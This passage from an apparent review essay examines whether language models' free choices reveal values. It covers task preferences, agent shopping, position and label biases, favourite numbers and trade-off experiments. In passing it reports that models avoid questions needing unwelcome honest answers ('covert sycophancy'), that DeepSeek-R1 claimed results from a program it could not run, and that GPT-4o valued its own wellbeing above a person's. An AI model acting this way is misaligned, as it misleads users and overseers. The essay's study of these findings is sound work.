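
P(shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a and b are fitted for each model and task. They then averaged this probability over the range of lengths the model usually produced and subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. For example, a model that took the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% of the time for creative tasks would have a gap of 0.30. A model that disliked all long outputs equally would have a gap of zero.

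The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap tended to grow with general capability. The gap's correlation with a standard capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason. With so few models, the second correlation could be due to chance. More capable reasoning models chose the longer version less often for tedious tasks and more often for creative ones, while in the other group the change came mainly from the tedious tasks.

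Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. The result is striking because companies sell language models partly to do tedious work. But the tedious tasks had wrong answers and the creative tasks did not. A model that gets each item right 99% of the time would complete a list of 80 without an error about 45% of the time, but a list of 160 only about 20% of the time. A model that tends to avoid mistakes might therefore choose the shorter list, however dull the work was. Testing tedious tasks with no wrong answers, or creative tasks with strict rules, would help separate the two explanations.

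### "Leisure" and unwelcome truths

The second experiment used questions from the website Quora. A person selected 180 of them, 20 in each of nine categories, such as explaining a concept, fixing a problem, giving relationship advice and making an ethical judgment. Wang and colleagues added 20 artificial questions in a tenth category, called "leisure". To create these, they asked the models for essays on any subject and had Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model, write a casual question that each essay could answer. For example, an essay about fungi led to a question about why scientists were finding out so many interesting things about them.

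Each model made 900 choices between questions from ten categories. Leisure questions scored highest for nearly all the models, often by hundreds of Elo points, followed by explaining concepts and fixing problems. Requests for recommendations and questions about ethics scored low for all 20 models. A model's top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, so it would nearly always choose the top one in a direct comparison. The models' rankings were also similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the category scores of a typical pair.

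Wang and colleagues point out that many of these models had extensive training in programming, yet they chose abstract reflection over solving someone's computer problem. The models also chose questions that led to the kind of text they already wrote without a question, which links two kinds of free behaviour. But this link may not show any further preference for reflection, because training that makes a certain style of essay very likely may lead a model both to write it when free and to favour questions that call for it. Also, another language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote all the others. Although that model was told to use messy, natural wording, the models choosing between the questions may still have responded to some trace of machine writing. Questions about recommendations or ethics written in the same way would have been a useful comparison.

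In a more detailed analysis, Wang and colleagues used 514 questions labelled on 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The table shows four of these effects as the chance that a model would choose a question with the feature over a similar question with little or none of it.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Implied chance of being chosen |
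|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

The first two results are unsurprising in models trained to be helpful and harmless. They also show a limit of the argument about evaluation, because a model could easily guess that an evaluator would prefer a helpful answer to a risky one, even in an experiment with no official right answer. Tedium aversion and the taste for leisure are harder to explain as a performance, because a model trying to look like a good assistant would more likely choose the longer list or the practical question.

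Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". They think that training against the open flattery of earlier models may have left a subtler tendency to avoid questions that call for an unflattering answer. The experiment provides better evidence that models avoid these questions than that the tendency arose in this way. The models could always answer another question instead, so their choices don't show that they would refuse to answer or soften the truth if a user asked only the question they avoided.

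A further difficulty is that each model labelled the questions itself, and Wang and colleagues used those labels to explain its choices. The 20 models agreed only moderately on the labels. Their agreement averaged 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was also 0.57 for unwelcome truths. When Wang and colleagues replaced each model's own labels with the most common label, the general pattern remained, but the estimates for obscenity and unwelcome truths changed most.

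Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their case, because a model avoids what it judges to be uncomfortable even when other models disagree. But a model may tend to label a question "uncomfortable" because it is unlikely to choose it, in which case the label partly restates the choice it is supposed to explain. They acknowledge the more general problem that the models may have responded to some other feature correlated with the labels.

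### Jobs, free time and coherence

The third experiment used 180 tasks, 20 from each of nine industries, from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic work from 44 occupations. The models compared tasks, chose one and started on it. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens, but the models had no way to know this when they chose. Professional, scientific and technical work scored highest, while real estate, retail and finance scored low. Agreement was weaker than for the Quora questions, with a typical correlation of 0.53 between two models' industry scores, and some pairs hardly agreed.

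Wang and colleagues give an aversion to real estate work as an example of an "emergent" preference, because it is hard to trace to any goal of training. But real estate tasks may also involve longer documents or different calculations than engineering tasks, and the experiment did not vary these separately from industry.

Wang and colleagues also removed the options and asked each model for 20 pieces of writing on any topic, in any format and style. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 pieces (84%) as contemplative, 19 as whimsical and 17 as lyrical. The most frequent subjects were memory and attention, and silence and stillness were also common. The models rarely wrote anything informative or instructive, although that is most of what their users ask for.

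The similarity disappeared when the models had tools. In another 20 sessions each, they could run commands, search the web and open pages for up to ten turns, and were told to do whatever they liked in their free time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, such as the Mandelbrot set, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models generally did more in each session, and some weaker models became confused by the tools and stopped early. A model's free behaviour depends on what is available to it, and the shared contemplative tone may reflect what models have learned to write when offered complete freedom. Tools make differences between models easier to see, as we would expect from the argument about weak situations, but some of those differences are in skill.

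The strongest general evidence for stable dispositions would be consistent choices. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A (the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67). They also had stronger preferences, with fitted choice rates further from 50%. The correlation between capability and preference strength was 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for occupational tasks.

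Position bias, which was extreme in some models, accounts for part of the first trend. Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two equally attractive occupational tasks with odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without models whose position bias was at least 200 Elo points, enough to give one position a win rate of about 76%. For the 14 models left in the Quora experiment, the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60, but a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. For the 13 left in the occupational experiment, the correlation was −0.25, which is easily explained by chance.

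Wang and colleagues still prefer the results for all 20 models, because they consider choices in a cycle incoherent whatever caused them. This is reasonable for measuring how consistently a model behaves, but less helpful for finding out whether it has values, because a model can produce fewer cycles just by being less sensitive to the order of the options. The trend in preference strength avoids this problem, since it comes from scores with the position effect removed. But choice rates can't separate the strength of a preference from noise, so more capable models may have less noisy choices rather than stronger preferences.

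The claim that many of these preferences are emergent is the least secure. Wang and colleagues did not have the base models, the versions before instruction tuning, so they could not test whether a preference came from pretraining or later training. They argue that no known training goal would produce an aversion to tedium or real estate, but training can also have unintended effects, as Ansari's comparisons of number choices before and after instruction tuning show. An unintended preference may still be a real disposition, but its origin matters for deciding whether it reflects a principle or a habit picked up from text.

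Anthropic has reported tests of its models' task preferences in system cards, its published reports on each model's capabilities and safety. Wang and colleagues cite the cards for Claude 4 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Mythos (2026). They say these tests also measure revealed preferences, but only for five features of a task: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and agency. Anthropic explicitly trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so a preference for those features may show that the training worked. Choices based on difficulty or urgency are closer to the free choices considered here, because a good assistant has no obvious duty to prefer hard tasks to easy ones.

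### Shopping without instructions

Most users give a model a job and leave some of the details open, rather than asking which of two tasks it would like to do. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in agents that operate a web browser. They built copies of six types of website, including an online shop and a flight booking service, and wrote 14 tasks, such as buying milk or choosing a restaurant for dinner. They tested four agents, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator.

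In some runs, the instructions described a user with a particular value or preference, such as tradition or vegan food. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that in the 55 completed runs where the instructions gave only the task, the agents leaned towards frugality and conformity. They tended to choose cheaper items, and they treated star ratings and bestseller labels as reasons to stop looking. In their reasoning traces, they often wrote that an item was affordable or well rated.

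The tendency to choose low prices was clearest for headphones, where the average choice was at about the 9th percentile of price, and for milk, where it was at about the 28th. Every choice of milk or headphones was among the cheapest 40%. For shoes, the average choice was at the 42nd percentile, and the average price was $44.26, compared with $50.09 for all suitable pairs. But these figures are based on very few purchases, since the 55 runs were spread over 14 tasks, an average of about four per task.

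The choices were also less free than they look. A user who asks for milk without naming a brand would probably be happy to pay less, so choosing a cheap carton may be a sensible guess about what the user wants. Ratings also carry some information about quality, so even someone with no wish to fit in might consult them. Testing whether an agent favours low prices for their own sake would require a case where the user has no reason to care about the price, such as two items that cost the user the same but have different list prices.

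The page layout could also explain the agents' choices. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, ranked the items by relevance, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues say the agents usually defaulted to the first option on the screen. On six of the 14 tasks, the researchers also added badges for discounts, bestsellers and popular choices. When the instructions named a value, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without. Agents told to be frugal consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less. They may have been responding to the badge, since a preference for low prices would have led them to the cheaper headphones in those cases.

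## The view that free choices show habits of training and presentation

The agents that bought headphones with a discount badge show how a free choice can mislead an observer about a model's values. The choice may reflect a value, but it may also result from a badge, an option's place in a list or a phrase that was common in the training text.

This weakens the argument from odds. The factor of about 3,700 came from comparing a helpful model with one that splits its choices evenly, but models without the relevant value rarely split them evenly. A model that merely favours familiar wording could choose the helpful tasks as often as a helpful model does, if those tasks usually have such wording. More trials of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two models.

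Even the way a model writes numbers can skew its choices. Suppose a model is asked for a number from 1 to 30 and writes it digit by digit, with no preference among the valid options at each step. It gives each of the nine possible first digits a probability of 1/9. No two-digit number in the range starts with 7, so the model stops there, and 7 gets about 11%. After a 1, the model can stop or add any of ten digits. Each of those 11 options has a probability of 1/11, so 17 gets 1/99 overall, or about 1%. This model would answer 7 eleven times as often as 17. Real models have learned more than this about numbers, but the example shows that a model can favor some answers without preferring any digit.

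### Letters, positions and identical options

The clearest cases involve choices between equivalent options. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 such choices, half in text and half with pictures. They told the models to choose at random and reply with only their choice, and repeated each test 50 times. In many of these tests, a model gave the same answer more than 90% of the time.

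To compare models, they used a randomness index based on entropy:

RI = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K,

where K is the number of options and p_k is the share of replies that chose option k. The index is 1 for an even spread and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. On the English text tasks, it ranged from 0.784 for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to 0.111 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

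The language of the request also changed which answers the models favoured. GPT 5.1 answered heads in 84% of coin tosses in English but 54% in Chinese. (Fifty tosses of a fair coin would usually give between 36% and 64% heads.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but strongly favoured heads in French. It is hard to think of a value that would explain this difference.

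The letters that label answers are one source of these habits. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that removing the letters from multiple-choice questions considerably reduced models' bias, while shuffling the letters among the positions made little difference, which suggests that the models were mostly biased toward particular letters rather than positions. But when Zheng and colleagues replaced the letters with shapes, Greek letters or random tags, the models favoured some of the new labels over others, often more strongly than they had favoured particular letters.

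An option's position in the list has a separate effect on whether a model chooses it. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose early options more often as the list grew longer, even when the options were numbered in descending order. Models also differ in which position they favour. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that several models from OpenAI, Meta and Google chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

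These habits influence a model's choices most when it has little other basis for choosing. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) estimated each model's lean towards particular letters from 5% of the questions in a test. In the remaining questions, the answers that changed with the order of the options leaned towards the same letters. The match was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it vanished when the letters in the estimate were scrambled. Correcting for the lean made the answers less lopsided, but they still changed with the order almost as often as before. Such a correction can therefore remove a bias without revealing a firm preference.

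*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models showed less position bias on exam questions, and that step-by-step reasoning also reduced it. But reasoning did not remove the bias from the portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied. One likely reason is that reasoning can find the right answer to an exam question, but there is no right answer when the options are equally good.

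Showing the options in every order removes the average effect of position, but not habits that depend on the options' wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested this by giving models the four answers to legal exam questions without the questions, with the right answer in each position in turn. If a model ignored the wording, its success rates for the four positions would add up to 1, however strongly it favoured one position. For one model they added up to 1.427, so something in the wording made it favour the right answers.

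Forcing a choice can also create a preference where a model would otherwise report none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked what they preferred. The models used these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of cases.

### Numbers, names and invented cities

Blumer and colleagues looked more systematically for habits of wording and content. They used 200 numbers between 0 and 999, 200 common American first names, and 199 city names that Gemini 2.5 Flash invented. For each type, they made 200 pairs and showed every pair in both orders under 50 wordings, which gave about 20,000 comparisons per model. They tested 29 features, such as length, alphabetical order and the share of vowels. The table shows how often the option with a given feature won.

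| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Name starts with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Name more common among babies in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Name more common among babies in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
| Number listed first | 59% | 50% | 63% | 48% | 57% |
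| Name listed first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |

The preference for larger numbers is far too strong to be a sampling accident. When Blumer and colleagues ranked the numbers at random and used that ranking to choose from every pair, the larger number won 48%, 55% and 41% of the time in three attempts. People who compare two amounts often want the larger one, and models may have learned this pattern from text and applied it to these questions, where nothing made a larger number better. The preference for modern names is easier to justify, since someone who asks about names may well be expecting a baby.

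Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time, which means that order decided most of its choices. If it had picked the same name in both orders every time, the first-listed name would have won half of the comparisons. To reach 82%, Haiku must have chosen the first-listed name in both orders for at least 64% of the pairs of names. The effect of order also depends on the subject. It was close to zero for GPT-5 Mini's choices of names and numbers, but the model chose the first-listed city only 39% of the time.

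Small changes of wording strengthened, weakened or even reversed some of these preferences. The 50 questions were all paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?", yet the answers to them differed by more than chance would explain for all 21 combinations of feature and subject that Blumer and colleagues tested. Some effects make sense, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly choosing the alphabetically first name when asked which of two it "would put first". But a plain request to "identify your preferred option" was also sometimes an outlier, for no obvious reason. Phrasing the question as a command tended to favour the first option, and choices between numbers were more sensitive to wording than choices between names or cities.

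The way the options were made also influenced the choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written its cities in runs that shared a theme, such as the seasons or places in the computer game The Sims 4. When it later compared the cities in pairs, it consistently favoured some themes, including mythology and ancient cities, over others, such as medieval trades and chess. Someone who saw only these choices might conclude that the model cares about history or myth.

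The preferences for larger numbers and modern names remain after averaging over both orders and all 50 wordings, so they are stable features of the models' choices that presentation cannot fully explain. But Blumer and colleagues mostly tested smaller and cheaper models, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest ones.

### Where favourite numbers come from

Studies of random numbers help to distinguish between what models learn from text and what later training adds. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a random number 75,600 times in total, using seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures. The answers often barely varied, and the most common ones changed with the model and the language of the request. Coronado-Blázquez attributes these patterns to biases in the training text, including people's habits when choosing numbers.

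One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning before it answered. In about 60% of its reasoning traces it considered dice, coins or similar devices, and in about 30% it tried to use personal details such as its "birthday". It often proposed running a computer program, and sometimes reported a result even though it couldn't run one. In about 60% of cases it simply chose a number in the end, often a well-known one such as 42 or 73. The number it settled on in the trace often differed from the one it finally gave, so the traces do not explain the choice.

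In Ansari's measurements, instruction tuning usually changed which number a model was most likely to choose, so it did more than sharpen what the model had learned from text. For the range 1 to 30, only three of the 15 models kept the same favourite after tuning. Gemma 3 (4B), a small Google model, gave 17 a probability of 0.03 before tuning, slightly below an equal share, and more than 0.999 afterwards. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 models and fell in the other five.

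Tuning did have some consistent effects. Before tuning, the models chose the two ends of the range, 1 and 30, about a third as often as a typical number in between, and afterwards they almost never chose them. They also began to avoid round numbers. In the range 1 to 100, the untuned models chose multiples of ten 92% as often as they would if every number were equally likely, and the tuned models almost never chose them.

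These patterns resemble the way people try to appear random. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka found that 28% of people asked for a number from 0 to 9 chose 7, and suggested that these people wanted their answer to look spontaneous. In Ansari's tests, 7 was also the most likely choice from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. But 17, often described as people's favourite number between 1 and 20, was the most likely choice from that range in only two of the 33. Ansari's prompt asked for a random integer, so a model may avoid 20 simply because 17 looks more random.

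The comparison therefore traces much of the concentration to later training, but it cannot identify which part of that training caused it, and the companies have not published the relevant data. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the versions before and after tuning needed different prompt formats. Some of the original favourites were also barely ahead of the other numbers, so a small change could have replaced them. Still, a favourite that appears during training and varies between closely related models looks much more like a side effect of training than a principle.

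In another experiment, models chose one option almost every time even when the prompt only slightly favored it. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45% of the time, it answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. The other seven models behaved similarly, switching from almost always "0" to almost always "1" as the requested probability passed 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum had almost no effect.

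The same thing happened in a more realistic problem. A piece of genetic code matched two genes equally well, and earlier matches suggested assigning it to gene A 40% of the time and gene B 60% of the time. Five models calculated these proportions correctly, then chose B almost every time. A model can therefore choose an option nearly 100% of the time when that option has only a modest advantage.

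When Yang and Zhang asked models to choose between two words with equal probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured "human" over "alien" and "sun" over "moon", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "moon". Gemini strongly favoured "sun" when it was listed first and requested 50% of the time, but never chose it when the requested share dropped to 49%. In this task, Gemini's preference could break a tie but had almost no effect once the requested probabilities differed slightly. Gemini might still have a real preference for "human", since a model with such a preference could set it aside to follow instructions.

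### Similar answers from different models

In many open-ended tasks, models from different companies tend to make the same choices. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. Their choices should differ more often if free choices reveal what is distinctive about each model.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied longer answers. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model, focusing on 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Some answers shared exact phrases. When asked to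 describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these measurements exaggerate the similarity because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. In their tests, between 20% and 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither study collected answers from people, so it is unclear whether people would also tend to give the same answers,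 such as comparing time to a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest used many different comparisons rather than forming a second group. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Changing the prompt made the answers more diverse, so the models can produce other metaphors with little prompting.

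Shared favourites fit the idea that models learn habits from similar text. Jiang and colleagues mention overlapping data and training on text written by other models as possible causes, but did not test either. Similar choices could also come from similar values, since most companies train their models to be helpful and harmless. That explanation is more plausible for a shared preference for useful tasks than for one for the word "serendipity".

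### Programming languages and tools

The same habits affect paid work such as coding. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) examined which languages models used when a coding task left the choice open. On all but one of the benchmarks, every model used Python for at least 93.5% of tasks. The models favoured Python even on benchmarks with published solutions in several languages, so they were probably not just repeating the language of those solutions.

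Python is often a sensible guess about what a user wants because it is popular, easy to read, and already installed on many programmers' computers. The high rate therefore doesn't show whether the model has a general preference for Python, has seen more Python code, or expects the user to prefer it. In each case, someone who doesn't name a language will nearly always get Python, even when another language would run faster or fit better with their existing code.

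In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a choice for which such explanations are less convincing. They put together ten groups of five online tools. The tools in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text, and the researchers wrote 100 requests per group that any of its tools could handle. Seven models answered each request five times, with a different tool listed first each time.

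On the scale Ansari used for numbers, the distance from an even spread averaged between 0.25 and 0.37 for the tools, out of a maximum of 0.8 with five options. The effect of a tool's position in the list was often as large, and for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp it was 0.504. If all of that excess went to one position, the tool there would receive about 70% of the requests instead of 20%. Models tended to rely more on position when no tool in the group stood out.

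Blankenstein and colleagues then looked for the causes. The best predictor they found was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request, and small edits to the descriptions changed which tool the models chose. They also trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million more tokens of text filled with information about one tool, which strengthened its bias towards that tool's provider. The training text was much more one-sided than ordinary data, but the result shows that repeated exposure can produce something that looks like a preference without teaching the model which tool is better. None of these causes fully explained the models' choices.

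Tool providers often charge for each request, so these biases can cost a company revenue because of its place in a list or the wording of its description. Users may also get slower or less reliable service. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having the model pick out the suitable tools and letting software choose among them at random, which greatly reduced the bias. A random draw can replace the model's choice without making the work worse, which is a reason to doubt that the choice expressed anything important.

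### When a habit would count as a value

Those who see free choices as good evidence can accept most of these findings and reply that a stable habit is still a disposition, and that its consequences don't depend on its cause. A company that wants to know how often its agent will choose a certain tool needs an accurate choice rate, whether or not the choice reflects a value. It also doesn't matter that a preference came from training, because any values a model has came from training too, just as people acquire many of theirs from their upbringing.

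This is a good defence of measuring free choices, but it doesn't justify every conclusion people might draw from them. The claim that a model chooses the first-listed name predicts what it will do with another list of names, while the claim that it values tradition also predicts its choices between holidays, buildings and recipes. There can be strong evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second.

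The preference for larger numbers that Blumer and colleagues found could easily be mistaken for a value. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between a programme that saves 300 people and one that saves 200. A model with this preference may choose 300 most of the time and so appear to value human life. The researcher can test this by also asking it to choose between an accident that kills 300 people and one that kills 200. A model that only favours larger numbers will still tend to choose 300, while one that values human life will choose 200.

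One reversal would not be enough to show a value, because the model might have learned a narrow rule about deaths. The evidence would be stronger if the same principle also predicted choices that share no obvious words, numbers or format, such as sending a flood warning before a perfume advertisement. The choices would have to stay the same when the order, labels, wording or language changed, and still depend on the consequences when a researcher swapped the descriptions. For example, a model that values privacy should favour whichever weather service collects less data, even if the other has a more appealing description. It should also switch when the services exchange their data policies, and make similar choices between maps or translation tools. If one principle predicted all of these choices better than familiarity, position and wording did, calling it a value would explain something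 that a list of habits could not.

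## The view that values show only when something is given up

People who hold the third view object to free choices as evidence of values, even after researchers have ruled out habits of wording and position. A model that is free to do either of two tasks gives up nothing by writing the flood warning instead of the perfume advertisement, so it may choose the warning whether public safety matters to it a great deal or hardly at all. Similarly, two shoppers may both buy fair-trade coffee when it costs no more than the ordinary kind, even though one would pay double for it and the other would switch to save a penny.

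On this view, what a chooser gives up for something measures how much it matters to the chooser. The informative cases are trade-offs, where each option is better in one respect and worse in another, and conflicts, where a model can't act on two values at once. A small influence can settle a choice when nothing weighs against it, which explains why an option's position decided so many of the choices between equally valued portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's experiment.

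### From direction to size

Suppose two models book deliveries for companies. Two couriers are equally fast and reliable, but one uses electric vans. When both couriers charge the same, each model chooses the electric courier 90% of the time. A researcher then raises the electric courier's price step by step.

| Extra cost of electric vans | Model A chooses them | Model B chooses them |
|---|---|---|
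| $0 | 90% | 90% |
| $0.50 | 50% | 87% |
| $1 | 10% | 84% |
| $2 | under 1% | 75% |
| $4 | under 1% | 50% |
| $8 | under 1% | 10% |

Both models favour electric vans in the first row, where the choice is free, but that row doesn't show how strong the preference is. The rising costs do, because model A stops favouring electric vans at $0.50 and model B at $4.

These figures come from the Bradley–Terry model with a price added:

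logit P(electric) = (v − kc) / τ,

where v is the worth of the electric vans to the model, c is the extra cost in dollars, k is the weight the model gives to each dollar, and τ is the amount of noise. The probability is 50% when c = v/k, which is the break-even price. The noise has dropped out. Halving τ would raise the free-choice rate from 90% to about 99%, but it would leave both break-even prices unchanged. A series of costs therefore gets around the problem that choice rates mix the strength of a preference with noise.

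The break-even price, though, only measures how much a model cares about clean vans relative to money. Model A may care as much about clean vans as model B does, but eight times as much about money. The researcher could test this by also finding each model's break-even price for something else, such as delivery an hour sooner. If A's price is again an eighth of B's, the difference probably comes from how the models treat money.

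In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) used this method on six models acting as personal assistants. The models decided whether a user should accept money for waiting, walking further, going hungry or receiving a painful shock. For each discomfort, the researchers tried 100 payments between €0.10 and €1,000 and estimated the payment at which the model would accept half the time. Most models switched sharply from refusing to accepting, so this payment was usually easy to find. For an hour's wait before an appointment, it ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

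The prices depended heavily on details that should have mattered less. For Mistral's model Mixtral 8x22B, the price of the hour was €7.95 if the prompt didn't specify the appointment, €31.98 if it was with a doctor and €2.10 if it was with a lawyer. Llama 3.3 70B accepted €0.96 in English but refused even €1,000 in Chinese. Models also sometimes refused money when there was no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and a price on waiting can't explain those refusals.

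### Exchange rates between outcomes

Much of the recent work on trade-offs builds on *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models, in both orders, and asked which one the model would prefer. Comparing every pair would have taken almost 125,000 questions, so they used an algorithm to select the most informative pairs. They then fitted Thurstone's model to the answers to estimate each outcome's utility, and checked how well these utilities predicted the language models' choices.

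The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had stronger preferences and fewer cycles (below 1% for the largest). In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, and that the models' preferences are more than scattered opinions copied from text.

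To measure how much the models valued different outcomes, they also varied quantities, such as the number of people from a country who are saved from a terminal illness. For each country they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people. Two groups are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. If countries X and Y have the same slope, a, this happens when

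N_Y / N_X = exp((b_X − b_Y) / a).

By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Such figures call for caution because, under this formula, the exchange rate rises steeply as a falls. If a is 1 and the two values of b differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is about 10. If a is 0.5, the same difference gives a rate of about 100. If the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, the model can therefore appear to have an extreme bias between countries even when the country has only a moderate effect.

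Mazeika and colleagues asked the models which state of the world they would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option would die. The models therefore never had to let ten people die to save one, and might have chosen whichever option sounded like better news. The researchers say their method mainly measures stated preferences. The method also forced the models to choose, whereas some Mistral models in *Mind the Gap* gave neutral answers in nearly all the scenarios meant to reveal their preferences.

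Later tests have weakened the claims about exchange rates and scale. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025) ran the published code on newer models and found no common ranking of countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Flash valued lives in its most favoured country only 33% more than in its least favoured. These runs covered only a few countries and used no reasoning, but they suggest that GPT-4o's exchange rates don't describe language models in general.

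In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models respond consistently as an outcome improves. They took 100 of the original outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. The versions might range from weak protection for an endangered species to its full recovery. Models then chose between each of the seven versions and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

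On average across 16 model settings, the rate rose or stayed level through all seven steps in only 59.5% of the series. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they could tell which was better. But improving an outcome didn't reliably make them more likely to choose it over something else. Larger models weren't always more coherent. GPT-5.4 passed in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54% and 74%.

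This test can be too strict, because one small dip fails a whole series, and too lenient, because a choice rate that never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate (80%) but the smallest share of series with a statistically reliable trend (58%). Some of its passes may come from comparisons it decided the same way at every step. Across all the models, 77% of the series had a reliable trend, so the choices roughly followed the improvements.

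Utilities that fit a model's choices between outcomes well may not predict its behavior in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that fitted utilities predicted further choices between outcomes, but that offering outcomes with higher utility did not lead to better work.

### Moral budgets and hotel rooms

Other researchers have borrowed methods that economists use to study trade-offs. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models five moral questions, to be answered on a scale from 0 to 5. One was whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society. In each of 161 rounds, the models had to choose one of 100 sets of answers to all five questions, and every set satisfied a constraint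 similar to a budget. For example, moving closer to a preferred answer on privacy might mean moving away from a preferred answer on honesty, at a rate that changed from round to round.

Seror then used GARP to test whether the choices were consistent. A list of 100 options might leave out the answer a consistent model would have chosen, so Seror compared each model's choices with simulated random choices from the same lists. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of the simulations, whereas chance alone would produce about two such models.

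The estimated ideal answers of these seven models were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral midpoint of 2.5. A model that always chose the most neutral set of answers would also be consistent, so passing the test doesn't show that a model has strong moral priorities. The models' answers also had no consequences outside the survey.

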